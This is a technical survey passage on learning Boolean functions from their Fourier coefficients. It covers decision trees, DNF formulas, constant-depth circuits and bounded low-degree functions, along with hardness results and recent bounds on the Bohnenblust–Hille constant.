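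The second round finds the relevant input in each group. The learner numbers the inputs in binary and makes one query per binary digit, flipping only the group members whose number has a 1 in that place. The output changes exactly when the relevant input's number has a 1 there. Ten queries identify one input among 1,000, so the selector needs 30, and the learner can send them all at once.

### Functions that are only close to sparse

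The same search works when f is not a small tree. Suppose some function g with t nonzero coefficients has squared distance η from f, and the learner searches at θ = √(ε/t). The squares of f's coefficients outside the t sets where g's coefficients are nonzero sum to at most η. Within those t sets, each coefficient the search misses has a square below ε/t, so the squares of the missed coefficients sum to at most ε. The learner's squared error is therefore at most η + ε, plus the sampling error of the estimates.

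This guarantee is weaker than it looks for ±1-valued functions. If f disagrees with a small tree on a fraction η of the strings, the squared distance between them is 4η, because each disagreement contributes 2². With 10% of the values corrupted, the bound on wrong predictions is 40%, although the tree itself is wrong on only 10%. Blum and colleagues choose each prediction at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the sum. This halves the bound to 20%, which is still twice the tree's error.

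Agnostic learning has the stricter goal of an error at most ε above the best tree's error η, for any f. *Agnostically Learning Decision Trees* (Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans, 2008) gives a query algorithm that does this in polynomial time. It minimises the average absolute error E|f − g|, which is 2η for the best tree, rather than the squared error, which is 4η. To turn a g with values between −1 and 1 into a prediction, the learner draws a uniformly random cutoff in that range and predicts +1 where g exceeds it and −1 elsewhere. The expected share of wrong predictions is exactly half of E|f − g|, so a g with average absolute error at most 2η + 2ε gives an expected error of at most η + ε.

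The learner therefore has to minimise E|f − g| over all functions g with spectral norm at most m. The best tree is one of these functions. This is a convex problem with 2ⁿ unknown coefficients, and the learner solves it by gradient descent without writing them all down:

1. Start with g = 0.
2. The best direction in which to move g(x) is the sign of f(x) − g(x), which takes one query to compute at any x. Run the search for heavy coefficients on this ±1-valued function.
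3. Add a small multiple of the heavy terms to g.
4. Shrink the coefficients of g until its spectral norm is at most m again, and return to step 2.

The coefficients below θ that the search misses change the estimated progress towards the best tree by at most 2mθ, because two functions of norm at most m differ by a function of norm at most 2m. Varun Kanade and Adam Kalai later derived the same result from boosting, a technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

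### DNF formulas

A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of inputs or their negations. Every decision tree can be written as a DNF with one term for each leaf labelled "true". No string satisfies two terms of such a DNF, and the bound on the spectral norm depends on this. Trevisan and Etesami note that some DNFs of size proportional to n have spectral norm exponential in n. Blum and colleagues cover the cases in between. If no string satisfies more than k of the s terms, a learner needs time polynomial in n, s^k and 1/ε^k.

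Blum and colleagues show that every DNF with s terms has a coefficient of size at least 1/(3s). If some term has v ≤ log₂(3s) inputs, fixing them so that the term holds makes the function true whatever the other inputs are, so its average over those other inputs has absolute value 1. This average is a signed sum of the coefficients on the 2^v subsets of the term's inputs, so at least one of them has size at least 2^(−v), which is at least 1/(3s). If every term has more than log₂(3s) inputs, the function is true on fewer than a third of the strings, so the coefficient on the empty set has size greater than 1/3.

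The learner can find this coefficient and predict with its parity, or with the opposite of that parity if the coefficient is negative. The prediction is right on at least 1/2 + 1/(6s) of the strings, which is 51.7% for ten terms. This makes it a weak learner, one that does only slightly better than chance.

Jeffrey Jackson's Harmonic Sieve turns the weak learner into a strong one by boosting. In each round the learner gives more weight to the strings its earlier parities got wrong, finds a parity that correlates with f under the new weights, and adds it to a weighted vote. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) gives the sieve's running time as polynomial in s, n and 1/ε under the uniform distribution with membership queries.

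For each weighting D, boosting needs a parity that correlates with f, and one always exists when f is a DNF with s terms. Let p be the probability under D that f is true. Some term holds with probability at least p/s, and its indicator has spectral norm 1, so some parity has correlation at least p/s with f in absolute value. The constant parity has correlation |1 − 2p|, and the larger of the two is at least 1/(2s + 1) for every p. To find such a parity, the learner runs the usual search on f(x) multiplied by the relative weight 2ⁿD(x). The boosting procedure is "smooth", meaning that it never puts too much weight on a single string, which keeps the values of this product small enough for the search to be efficient.

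*Learning and smoothed analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) shows that heavy coefficients identify a DNF even when they hold little of its Fourier weight. If f is a DNF with s terms, and g takes values between −1 and 1 and has all its coefficients within γ of those of f, then E|f − g| is at most (2s + 1)γ. Where f is true, f − g never changes sign, so the error there is at most the sum of the errors over the s terms. Each term contributes at most γ, because the absolute values of its indicator's Fourier coefficients sum to 1. The strings where f is false add at most another (s + 1)γ.

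### Where a small norm fails, and where it is not needed

By Parseval's identity, the spectral norm of a ±1-valued function is at most 2^(n/2). The function built from 500 pairs of inputs reaches this maximum. Its coefficients all have size 2^(−500), so the search returns nothing for it. Most Boolean functions also have a large norm.

The learner can still succeed on some functions with a large norm. Bellare proves that the majority function, which outputs the more common value among its inputs, has norm at least about 1.6 · 2^(n/2)/√n when n is a multiple of four. For 21 inputs, majority has a coefficient of 0.176 on each single input and on the set of all 21, while every other coefficient is below 0.01 in absolute value. A search at θ = 0.1 therefore returns 22 sets. They hold only 68% of the Fourier weight, but the sign of the sum of their terms equals the majority function. It is not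 known whether queries are enough to learn the sign of every sparse sum of parities efficiently.

The guarantee also holds only for uniformly random strings. Servedio describes query algorithms, some based on learning finite automata, that learn small trees under any distribution, but they assume that f is a small tree. For arbitrary f, a more flexible learner would check random samples from an unknown distribution and either give a near-optimal answer or refuse to answer, with refusal not allowed when the distribution is uniform. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that the algorithms of Kushilevitz and Mansour and of Gopalan and colleagues cannot be adapted to do this efficiently. Both use queries only to estimate averages, which are not enough on their own to learn small trees efficiently from samples.

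### Learning a tree as a tree

The learner's output is the sign of a sum of parities, which is hard to read. For a tree with 100 leaves and ε = 0.1, the bound allows up to 100,000 terms. Even for the selector, a reader has to work out that (x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₃)/2 means "if x₁ then x₂, otherwise x₃". A proper learner must instead return a tree, which people often want because they can follow its tests.

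The natural greedy approach, which tests the input with the largest influence at the root and then does the same on each side, can build a larger tree than necessary. In the selector, all three inputs have influence 1/2, so the learner may test x₂ first. It then has to test x₁ and x₃ on both sides, which gives six leaves instead of four. A 2020 analysis shows that a greedy learner can need about m^(log m) leaves to predict, with any useful accuracy, a function that has an m-leaf tree.

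Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, try several inputs at each node. They prove that any tree with m leaves can be pruned until every test is on an input with influence at least τ at that node, while changing at most a fraction τ · log₂ m of the outputs. The influences in such a tree sum to at most log₂ m, so each test has at most (log₂ m)/τ candidate inputs. With 1,024 leaves and an allowed error of 0.1, that is at most 1,000 candidates, however many inputs f has. For trees of polynomial size and constant ε, the running time is n^(O(log log n)). The output has at most m leaves, and the guarantee is agnostic.

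Blanc and Lange asked for a polynomial-time version in *Open Problem* (2022). *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) still uses the 2021 algorithm as its tree learner under the uniform distribution.

Hardness results explain part of the difficulty. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning*, prove that, even with queries, it is NP-hard to return a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size. Their proof uses specially built distributions, so it leaves the uniform case open. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) cites a stronger bound from 2023 as evidence that greedy learning's running time is close to optimal. Koch and colleagues list that bound as applying to learners that have only random examples. It also assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes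 exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, so the bound is no longer supported. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the refutation that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

### Language models of low logit rank

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves a learning theorem for language models that implies a weaker form of the Kushilevitz–Mansour theorem. A model here is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). The learner may submit any opening sequence and receives the log probability of every possible next token.

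Subtracting each opening's average from these numbers gives a matrix with one row per opening and one column per continuation. The model has logit rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. If a model is close enough to logit rank d, the learner can closely approximate its distribution with a number of queries polynomial in d, the sequence length and the number of tokens.

A sparse Boolean function fits this framework. Let the sequence be n fair random ±1 bits followed by one last bit, whose log-odds equal a weighted sum of d parities of the first n bits. A model can produce the last bit by tracking d numbers, one for each parity, that all start at 1. Each time it reads a −1, it flips the sign of every number whose parity includes that position. After n bits, these numbers equal the parities, and their weighted sum gives the log-odds. The logit rank is therefore at most d,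 and a learner that copies the model has learned the function.

The version for Boolean functions is weaker because its error can exceed the distance from f to the nearest sparse function by a factor polynomial in n and d, whereas the Kushilevitz–Mansour error exceeds that distance by at most a constant factor. Its query bound is also far larger. It includes the sequence length to the power 13, which for 20 inputs is about 8 × 10^16, while the full table of the function has about a million entries.

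The theorem also covers distributions far from uniform, where Fourier methods seem unlikely to work. It is less clear whether it covers real models. The theorem requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to be below d^(−9.5). Golowich and colleagues measured this error for OLMo2-1b, a small open language model, and found that it falls roughly as d^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank.

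## Estimating every low-degree coefficient: the Linial–Mansour–Nisan algorithm

The Goldreich–Levin search and the learner built on it need membership queries. A learner that has only random examples can still estimate any one coefficient by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over the examples, but it has to know which sets S to try. In *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) proposed estimating the coefficient of every set of at most d inputs. This low-degree algorithm works when almost all of f's Fourier weight, the sum of its squared coefficients, is on these sets. They proved that small circuits with few layers have this property.

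### The algorithm and its error

1. Draw m random examples (x, f(x)).
2. For every set S of at most d inputs, compute c_S, the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all m examples.
3. Output h(x) = Σ c_S χ_S(x), or the sign of h(x) if f takes only the values ±1.

The learner uses the same m examples for every set. The difference f − h has the coefficient f̂(S) − c_S on each set of at most d inputs and f̂(S) on each larger set, so Parseval's identity gives

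E[(f − h)²] = Σ_{|S|≤d} (f̂(S) − c_S)² + Σ_{|S|>d} f̂(S)².

The first sum is the estimation error, which shrinks as m grows. The second is the weight above degree d, which depends only on f and d. A class of functions has low-degree concentration if, for some d much smaller than n, the second sum is at most ε for every function in the class. If the estimation error is also at most τ, the squared error is at most ε + τ, and so is the share of strings on which the sign of h is wrong.

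For the selector, d = 2 includes all the weight. With d = 1, half of the weight is missing and h is close to (x₂ + x₃)/2. The bound on wrong predictions is then 50%, but the actual figure is about 25%, because h predicts correctly when x₂ = x₃ and its sign is effectively a guess when they differ.

### Examples against computing time

By the Chernoff bound, the average of m independent ±1 values differs from its mean by more than b with probability at most 2e^(−mb²/2). If there are N sets to estimate, the chance that any of the N estimates is off by more than b is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

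m = (2/b²) ln(2N/δ).

Adding the failure probabilities does not require independent estimates, so one batch of examples is enough for all of them. The table uses n = 1,000 inputs and b = δ = 0.05.

| Degree d | Coefficients N | Examples for every estimate to be within 0.05 | Products f(x)χ_S(x) to add up | Examples for an expected total squared error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 8,480 | 8.5 million | 20,000 |
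| 2 | 500,501 | 13,450 | 6.7 billion | 10 million |
| 3 | 166,667,501 | 18,100 | 3.0 trillion | 3.3 billion |
| 4 | 41.6 billion | 22,500 | 940 trillion | 830 billion |

Going from degree 2 to degree 3 takes about a third more examples, but 333 times as many coefficients and about 450 times as much arithmetic.

If f is the selector hidden among 1,000 inputs, 13,450 examples are enough to find it, because the estimates of its four nonzero coefficients are at least 0.45 in absolute value and the other 500,497 are at most 0.05. But the low-degree algorithm keeps every estimate, including those that are pure noise. Each estimate has an expected squared error of (1 − f̂(S)²)/m, so the expected total is close to N/m. For degree 2 and 13,450 examples, that is about 37, while the total weight of f is 1. So h(x) is f(x) plus noise with a standard deviation of about 6, and its sign agrees with f on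 only about 57% of new strings.

The learner needs about N/τ examples to bring the expected total down to τ, as shown in the last column of the table. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ takes more examples if the learner gets it by making every estimate accurate to within √(τ/N). The formula then gives (2N/τ) ln(2N/δ), or 337 million examples for degree 2. Since N grows like n^d, this is the order of (n^d/τ) ln(n^d/δ) that MIT's *Lecture 15* derives. The next section shows how discarding small estimates can reduce the number of examples to the order of log n when f has low degree.

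### Circuits with few layers

The circuits that Linial and colleagues studied consist of alternating layers of AND and OR gates. A gate can have any number of wires coming in, and the bottom layer reads the inputs and their negations. The depth D is the number of layers and the size s is the number of gates. A DNF formula, for example, is a circuit of depth 2. Complexity theorists had already shown that small circuits of fixed depth cannot even roughly approximate the parity of all n inputs, which means that one particular coefficient is tiny. Linial and colleagues extended this to the total weight on all large sets:

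Σ_{|S|>t} f̂(S)² ≤ 2s · 2^(−t^(1/D)/20).

The right-hand side equals ε when t = (20 log₂(2s/ε))^D. If D is fixed and s is polynomial in n, t is a power of log n, so the low-degree algorithm learns the circuit in time n^(O((log n)^D)). This quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

The proof applies a random restriction to the circuit, leaving each input free with probability p and fixing the others by fair coin tosses. Johan Håstad's switching lemma says that if each term of a DNF has at most w inputs, the restricted function can be computed by a decision tree of depth less than k, except with probability at most (5pw)^k. If w = 3 and p = 1/30, this is 2^(−k), so fewer than 1% of restrictions require a tree of depth 7 or more. The bound doesn't depend on the number of terms or inputs. When p is much smaller than 1/w, most terms contain a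 fixed input with the wrong value and disappear. A term remains undecided only if all its fixed inputs have the right value and at least one input stays free.

In a deeper circuit, suppose the bottom layer consists of AND gates and the second of OR gates, so that each second-layer gate computes a DNF. A random restriction turns each DNF into a shallow decision tree, which can be written as an AND of small ORs. The third layer also consists of AND gates, so it absorbs the new ANDs and the circuit loses a layer. Repeating this with fresh restrictions leaves a circuit of depth 2, and one more restriction turns that into a shallow tree. O'Donnell sets the tree depth to log₂(2s/ε). Each gate then fails to become a tree that shallow with probability at most ε/(2s), so the chance that any of the s gates fails is at most ε/2. Terms with many inputs are handled separately. An AND of log₂(s/ε) or more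 inputs is true on at most a fraction ε/s of the strings, so deleting all such gates changes f on at most a fraction ε.

It remains to get from the restricted function back to f. In the selector, fixing x₁ changes the coefficient on {2} from 1/2 to 1/2 + x₁/2, which is either 1 or 0. Its average square is 1/2, the sum of the squares of the old coefficients on {2} and {1, 2}. The same holds in general: on average, the weight that f has on a set U moves to the part of U that stays free. The expected weight of the restricted function on sets of k or more inputs is therefore

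Σ_U f̂(U)² · Pr[at least k members of U stay free].

A tree of depth less than k has no weight on such sets, so this sum is at most the probability ε that the circuit fails to collapse. If U has at least 3k/p members, at least k of them stay free with probability at least 1/3. The weight of f on sets with at least 3k/p members is therefore at most 3ε.

### How far the degree can come down

The collapse takes D restrictions in the original proof. The first only removes wide gates from the bottom layer. Håstad's *A slight sharpening of LMN* (2002) replaces it by fixing inputs one at a time, choosing those that appear in many wide gates. For a fixed ε, this lowers the necessary degree from the order of (log s)^D to (log s)^(D−1). *Criticality of AC0 formulae* (2022) treats formulas, circuits in which each gate feeds only one other gate, and proves that their weight above degree k falls exponentially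 in k, whereas the 1993 bound falls exponentially only in the D-th root of k.

The degree cannot be much lower, because a circuit of depth D and polynomial size can compute the parity of (log n)^(D−1) inputs, and a parity has all its Fourier weight on the set of those inputs. A DNF with 512 terms can compute the parity of ten inputs. If those ten are hidden among 1,000, the low-degree algorithm must go up to d = 10 to detect the parity, which means estimating 2.6 × 10²³ coefficients.

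These theorems describe how the degree grows, but their constants are too large to be useful for circuits of moderate size. For a DNF with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 gates, and with ε = 0.1, the 1993 bound gives a degree of about 81,700. Trevisan's *Notes for Lecture 27* (2004) gives a shorter proof with better constants, but the degree is still about 5,600. Both numbers exceed the number of inputs, so neither bound rules out weight on even the largest sets. A cruder argument does better when the terms are small. An exercise in O'Donnell is to show that the influences of a DNF with at most w inputs per term sum to at most w. This sum is also the average size of a set S, weighted by f̂(S)². With w = 3, at most 5% of the weight can therefore lie on sets of 60 or more inputs.

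Other classes of functions also have low-degree concentration. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known running times, which correspond to the degrees below, up to constant factors.

| Functions | Degree needed for error ε |
|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 1/ε² |
| Any Boolean combination of m linear classifiers | m²/ε² |
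| Monotone functions | √n/ε |
| Circuits of depth D and polynomial size | a power of log(n/ε) that grows with D |

A linear classifier outputs +1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a cutoff, and −1 otherwise. The low-degree algorithm learns linear classifiers in time polynomial in the number of inputs n for any fixed error ε, but the polynomial is enormous. An error of 10% calls for a degree on the order of 100, and with 1,000 inputs that means estimating more than 10^139 coefficients. Servedio explains that linear programming learns a single linear classifier in polynomial time if the labels contain no errors. The low-degree algorithm is therefore mainly of interest for noisy labels and for combinations of classifiers.

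Adding even one such classifier to a circuit makes the analysis harder. *Learning and Lower Bounds for AC0 with Threshold Gates* (Gopalan and Servedio, 2010) proves a concentration bound for circuits whose top gate is a linear classifier, but the resulting running time is well above quasi-polynomial. The tails are also heavier. The majority function on n inputs has a squared coefficient of order 1/n on the set of all n inputs, so any bound that covers majority must allow at least that much weight above degree n − 1.

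The analysis above applies only to uniform strings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the algorithm also works for some correlated inputs, as do Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models*.

### Kharitonov's hardness result

The quasi-polynomial running time is probably close to the best possible for circuits of large depth. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993), Kharitonov assumed that factoring the product of two large primes of a certain type takes time 2^(m^c) for m-bit products, for some constant c > 0. He proved that there is then a constant β > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large depth D, no learner can predict polynomial-size circuits of depth D noticeably better than chance in fewer than about n^((log n)^(βD)) steps. The bound holds under the uniform distribution, even if the learner can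 make membership queries.

The proof builds a pseudorandom generator into a circuit. The generator starts from a secret product N and a secret number x, squares x repeatedly modulo N, and outputs one bit after each squaring. Anyone who can tell its output from coin tosses can factor N. Each of Kharitonov's functions takes an input i and returns the generator's bit at the position given by i's last few binary digits, so the positions repeat. N and x are only a power of log n bits long, which is short enough for a small circuit of fixed depth to compute any bit directly. A learner that predicts the bit at a new position can tell the output from coin tosses, so it can be used to factor N.

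This rules out a polynomial-time learner for circuits of every fixed depth. It also rules out a quasi-polynomial bound with the same power of log n for every depth, so the exponent has to depend on the depth, as it does in the theorem of Linial and colleagues. The obstacle is computing time, because a learner with enough time to factor N could succeed with few examples.

The proof does not specify how large D must be, so it may not apply to shallow circuits. Jackson's sieve learns DNFs, which have depth 2, in polynomial time with queries. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), Applebaum and Raykov showed in 2016 that depth-3 circuits are hard to learn under the uniform distribution, but their result relies on the security of one specific candidate generator. For learning DNFs from random examples alone, Servedio cites a 1990 algorithm that runs in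 time n^(O(log(n/ε))) but needs only polynomially many examples, because it searches for short terms instead of estimating coefficients.

### When the weight is not at low degree

The low-degree algorithm runs the same way, and estimates coefficients equally accurately, whether or not f has low-degree concentration. With enough examples, h approaches the part of f's expansion up to degree d. That part has the smallest squared error of any polynomial of degree at most d, but the error equals f's weight above degree d, and more examples cannot reduce it. If f is the parity of three inputs and d = 2, the true value of every coefficient the learner estimates is zero, so h is only sampling noise and its sign is right half the time.

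Predictions can be accurate even when f has a large weight above degree d. The majority function on 21 inputs, for example, has 35% of its weight above degree 1, but the sign of its degree-1 part is right on every string. When f only resembles a function with low-degree concentration, the learner can fit a polynomial of degree d that minimises the average absolute error on the examples, instead of estimating coefficients one by one. Servedio reports that this method predicts almost as well as the best function in the class but takes somewhat longer to run.

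The learner can measure its error without assuming anything about f by testing the sign of h on examples it did not use to estimate the coefficients. The 738 examples that suffice to estimate a ±1-valued average to within 0.1 are also enough to estimate the share of wrong predictions to within 5 percentage points, whatever n and d are. If a prediction rule makes no mistakes on 60 fresh examples, the learner can be 95% confident that the rule's error is below 5%.

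The learner can't use the original examples for this test. When it computes h at one of them, that example's own contribution to the estimates adds f(x)·N/m to the result. With degree 2 and 13,450 examples, this term is ±37 and the noise is about 6, so the sign of h is right on practically every example the learner has already seen, but right on only 57% of new strings.

A high error on fresh examples can mean that d is too low or that m is too small. To find out which, the learner can split its m examples into two halves, estimate every coefficient from each half, multiply the two estimates for each set, and add up the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so each product has expected value f̂(S)², and the sum estimates the weight of f up to degree d. The standard deviation of the sum is about 2√N/m. With 1,000 inputs, about 28,000 examples are enough to estimate the weight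 up to degree 2 to within 0.1, and about 520,000 are enough for degree 3. Learning the coefficients to a total squared error of 0.05 takes 10 million examples for degree 2 and 3.3 billion for degree 3. For a ±1-valued function, a result near 1 means that almost all the weight is on sets of size at most d, so the learner needs more examples or should discard small estimates. A result near 0.6 means that about 40% of the weight is on larger sets, so the learner has to raise d or use a different method.

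## Learning bounded low-degree functions from few random examples

The low-degree algorithm needs so many examples because it keeps every estimate, including those that are pure noise. If f is exactly of degree at most d, the learner can reduce the noise in its estimates, and the number of examples it needs then grows only as log n. How it should reduce the noise depends on whether f takes only the values ±1 or can take any value between −1 and 1.

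### Rounding when the values are ±1

The coefficients of any ±1-valued function of degree d, like those of a shallow decision tree, are whole multiples of 2^(1−d), so at most 4^(d−1) of them are nonzero. We can show this by recoding each input as bᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)/2 and the output as g = (1 − f)/2, so that all of them are 0 or 1. As a polynomial in the bᵢ, g has whole-number coefficients, because each one is a sum of values of g with plus and minus signs. The recoding doesn't change the degree, so each product in the polynomial has at most d factors. Substituting (1 − xᵢ)/2 back into a product of k factors gives parities with coefficients ±2^(−k). The Fourier coefficients of g are therefore multiples of 2^(−d), and those of f = 1 − 2g are multiples of 2^(1−d).

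Rounding, which recovers shallow trees exactly from queries, therefore also works with random examples. Every estimate has to be within half the spacing, 2^(−d), and by the Chernoff bound this takes

m = 2 · 4^d · ln(2N/δ)

random examples, where N is the number of sets of at most d inputs. For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, that is about 540 examples at degree 2, 2,900 at degree 3 and 14,400 at degree 4. Without rounding, the low-degree algorithm needs 3.3 billion examples at degree 3 and still has a squared error of 0.05. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning low-degree quantum objects*, wrote the argument out because it seemed little known. Other researchers had recently published a bound of order 2^(d²) · log n for the same problem.

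Rounding depends on assuming the correct degree. The majority function on 21 inputs has a coefficient of 0.176 on each single input. A learner that assumes degree 2 rounds to multiples of 1/2, so it sets all of these coefficients to zero and returns the zero function.

A ±1-valued function of degree d also depends on few inputs, however large n is. Its influences sum to at most d, because each squared coefficient counts once for each input in its set. Flipping an input that matters changes the output on at least a fraction 2^(1−d) of the strings, since the change is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − 1 in the other inputs. So at most d · 2^(d−1) inputs matter, which is 12 for degree 3. Zhang cites later work that lowers this bound to the order of 2^d. The order can't be lowered further, because a function that uses d − 1 inputs to select which of 2^(d−1) others to output has degree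 d.

### The Eskenazis–Ivanisvili theorem

If f can take any value between −1 and 1, its coefficients need not lie on a grid. The average of the inputs, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, has degree 1 and n coefficients of size 1/n. At degree d, about n^d coefficients can be nonzero, and for decades the best known number of examples was also of order n^d. *Tight bounds on the Fourier growth of bounded functions on the hypercube* (2021) lowered the power of n to d − 1. Later that year, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, removed it entirely. They proved that if f has degree at most d and values in [−1, 1], then

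m = e⁸ d² · B^(2d) · ln(n/δ) / ε^(d+1)

random examples are enough to learn f with squared error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number B depends on d but not on n. It comes from an inequality that mathematicians proved in the 1930s for a different purpose.

### The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality

Parseval's identity limits the number of heavy coefficients, so the difficulty lies in the small ones. There may be millions of them, and a learner can safely discard them only if the sum of their squares is small.

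At degree 1 this is easy to prove. Let f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. For some string x, every term has the same sign, so |f(x)| equals the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Since |f| is at most 1, so is that sum. The squares of the coefficients smaller than θ in absolute value add up to at most θ times the sum, which is at most θ. The argument needs f to be bounded. For example, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n is unbounded as n grows, since it equals √n on the string of all +1s. Each of its coefficients is only 1/√n, but their squares add up to 1.

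At degree 2, the sum of the absolute values of a bounded function's coefficients can grow with n. Suppose 1,024 inputs are split into two groups of 512, and a 512 × 512 table of signs has orthogonal rows. Multiplying each sign by the matching pair of inputs, one from each group, and adding the 262,144 products gives a total of at most 512^(3/2) in absolute value. Dividing by that number gives a function bounded by 1. Its coefficients all have size 0.000086, and their absolute values add up to 22.6. Doubling the table's width and height multiplies this sum by √2, so no fixed bound holds for every n. But if each absolute value is first raised to the power 4/3, the sum is exactly 1 for every table size.

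In 1930 Littlewood proved that the sum of the 4/3 powers stays bounded for all functions of this two-group kind. A year later Bohnenblust and Hille extended the result to higher degrees, to answer a question of Harald Bohr about the convergence of infinite series. The version for the Boolean cube states that if f has degree at most d and values in [−1, 1], then

Σ_S |f̂(S)|^p ≤ B^p, where p = 2d/(d + 1).

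The exponent p is 1 at degree 1, 4/3 at degree 2 and 3/2 at degree 3, and it approaches 2 as d grows. Parseval's identity gives the same bound with exponent 2 and B = 1, but that does not force the squares of the small coefficients to have a small sum. With p below 2, the square of a coefficient with magnitude below θ is at most θ^(2−p) times the p-th power of its magnitude. The squares of all the small coefficients therefore add up to at most θ^(2−p) · B^p, which goes to zero with θ at a rate that does not depend on n.

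### Why the number of inputs drops out

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili change the low-degree algorithm in one respect: the learner discards small estimates. At degree 3 the steps are:

1. Estimate every coefficient on at most three inputs to within b, using one batch of random examples.
2. Discard every estimate smaller than 3b in absolute value.
3. Output the sum of the remaining terms.

For general d, the cutoff is (1 + √(d+1)) · b.

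Suppose every estimate is within b of the true value. Each coefficient the learner keeps has true size at least 2b, so by the inequality with p = 3/2 there are at most (B/2b)^(3/2) of them. Each adds at most b² to the squared error, so together they add at most 0.36 · B^(3/2) · √b. Each coefficient the learner discards has true size below 4b, so its square is at most √(4b) times the 3/2 power of its size. The discarded squares add up to at most 2 · B^(3/2) · √b. The total squared error is at most 2.36 · B^(3/2) · √b, a bound that does not contain n.

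Setting this equal to ε gives the accuracy b that the learner needs, and the Chernoff bound then gives about 61 · B⁶ · ln(2N/δ)/ε⁴ examples. This count depends on the number of inputs only through ln N, which appears because all N estimates must be accurate at once.

The smallest valid B at degree 2 or higher is unknown, but it is at least 2^((d−1)/d) because selectors reach that value. For example, the three-input selector has degree 2 and four coefficients of size 1/2, whose 4/3 powers add up to 1.59, so B is at least 1.59^(3/4) = √2. Arunachalam and colleagues proved that 2^((d−1)/d) is always enough for ±1-valued functions. The last column of the table assumes it is also enough for all bounded functions, so the column shows the fewest examples that the proof could guarantee with the cutoff above. The target is a squared error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

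| Inputs | Degree | Low-degree algorithm, expected error 0.1 | With small estimates discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5.0 million | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.7 billion | 220 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 5.0 trillion | 5.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 430 million |

Discarding reduces the number of examples needed only slightly with 1,000 inputs at degree 2, but enormously with a million. Halving the target error ε doubles the number of examples for the low-degree algorithm, but multiplies the number guaranteed to suffice for the new method by 2^(d+1), which is 16 at degree 3. Dividing f by 10 also shrinks the target error, since a squared error of 1 becomes 0.01.

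### Lower bounds

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili show that a learner that fails with probability at most 1/(2n) needs more than log₂ n examples. To prove this, they consider the functions x₁ and x₂, which both have degree 1. These functions agree on all of m random examples with probability 2^(−m), and when they do, no learner can tell them apart.

Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck (2023), in *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials*, proved a stronger lower bound that also covers learners that choose their queries. For large n, learning all ±1-valued functions of degree d takes on the order of 2^d · log n queries. The lower bound for learning decision trees of depth d exactly has the same order, but this one holds even if the learner may make some errors. They build a large family of such trees by placing inputs at random, so that any two trees disagree on many strings, and count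 the bits needed to specify one. The bound applies to bounded functions too, since these include ±1-valued functions. For 1,000 inputs and degree 3, the bound is about 25 queries, while rounding uses 2,900 examples.

The logarithm also depends on allowing some error. Eskenazis and colleagues show that recovering every bounded function of degree d exactly takes N queries, one for each possible coefficient, even if the learner chooses the queries. With 1,000 inputs and degree 3, that is 166,667,501 queries. It is an open question whether the factor 1/ε^(d+1) is necessary.

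### The 2026 bounds on the constant

The sample size in the theorem depends on B^(2d), so the growth of B with the degree d matters. In 2019 Defant, Mastyło and Pérez proved that B is at most exp(κ√(d log d)) for some constant κ. The exponent of the sample size therefore has a term of order d^(3/2) · √(log d).

Two papers from September 2026 proved that B grows only polynomially in d. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust-Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (Ivanisvili, 2026) showed that B ≤ K · d^27 for some constant K, and *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (Slote, Tseng and Volberg, 2026) lowered the exponent to 2.943. Both adapt a method for polynomials in complex variables from *Polynomial growth of complex polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille constants* (Pellegrino and Teixeira, August 2026).

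Ivanisvili's proof bounds a quantity M in terms of itself, where M is the largest value that a weighted version of the coefficient sum can take over all functions of degree at most d with values in [−1, 1]. The proof assigns each input to one of two groups by a coin toss. With probability above 86%, a set of 12 or more inputs has at least a sixth of its members in each group. Fixing the inputs in one group leaves a function of the others that still has degree at most d and values in [−1, 1], so M also bounds its weighted sum. With suitable weights, the sets of 12 or more inputs contribute at most 3M/4. The smaller sets contribute at most a constant times d^22, so M is at most four times that bound. Removing the weights multiplies the bound by another factor of d^5.

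Slote and colleagues get their smaller exponent mainly by treating sets of one, two and three inputs more carefully, and they expect further improvement is possible. B could grow far more slowly, and in 2023 Eskenazis and colleagues knew of no proof that it increases without limit.

Substituting either bound into the theorem gives a sample size of

exp(O(d log d)) · ln(n/δ) / ε^(d+1).

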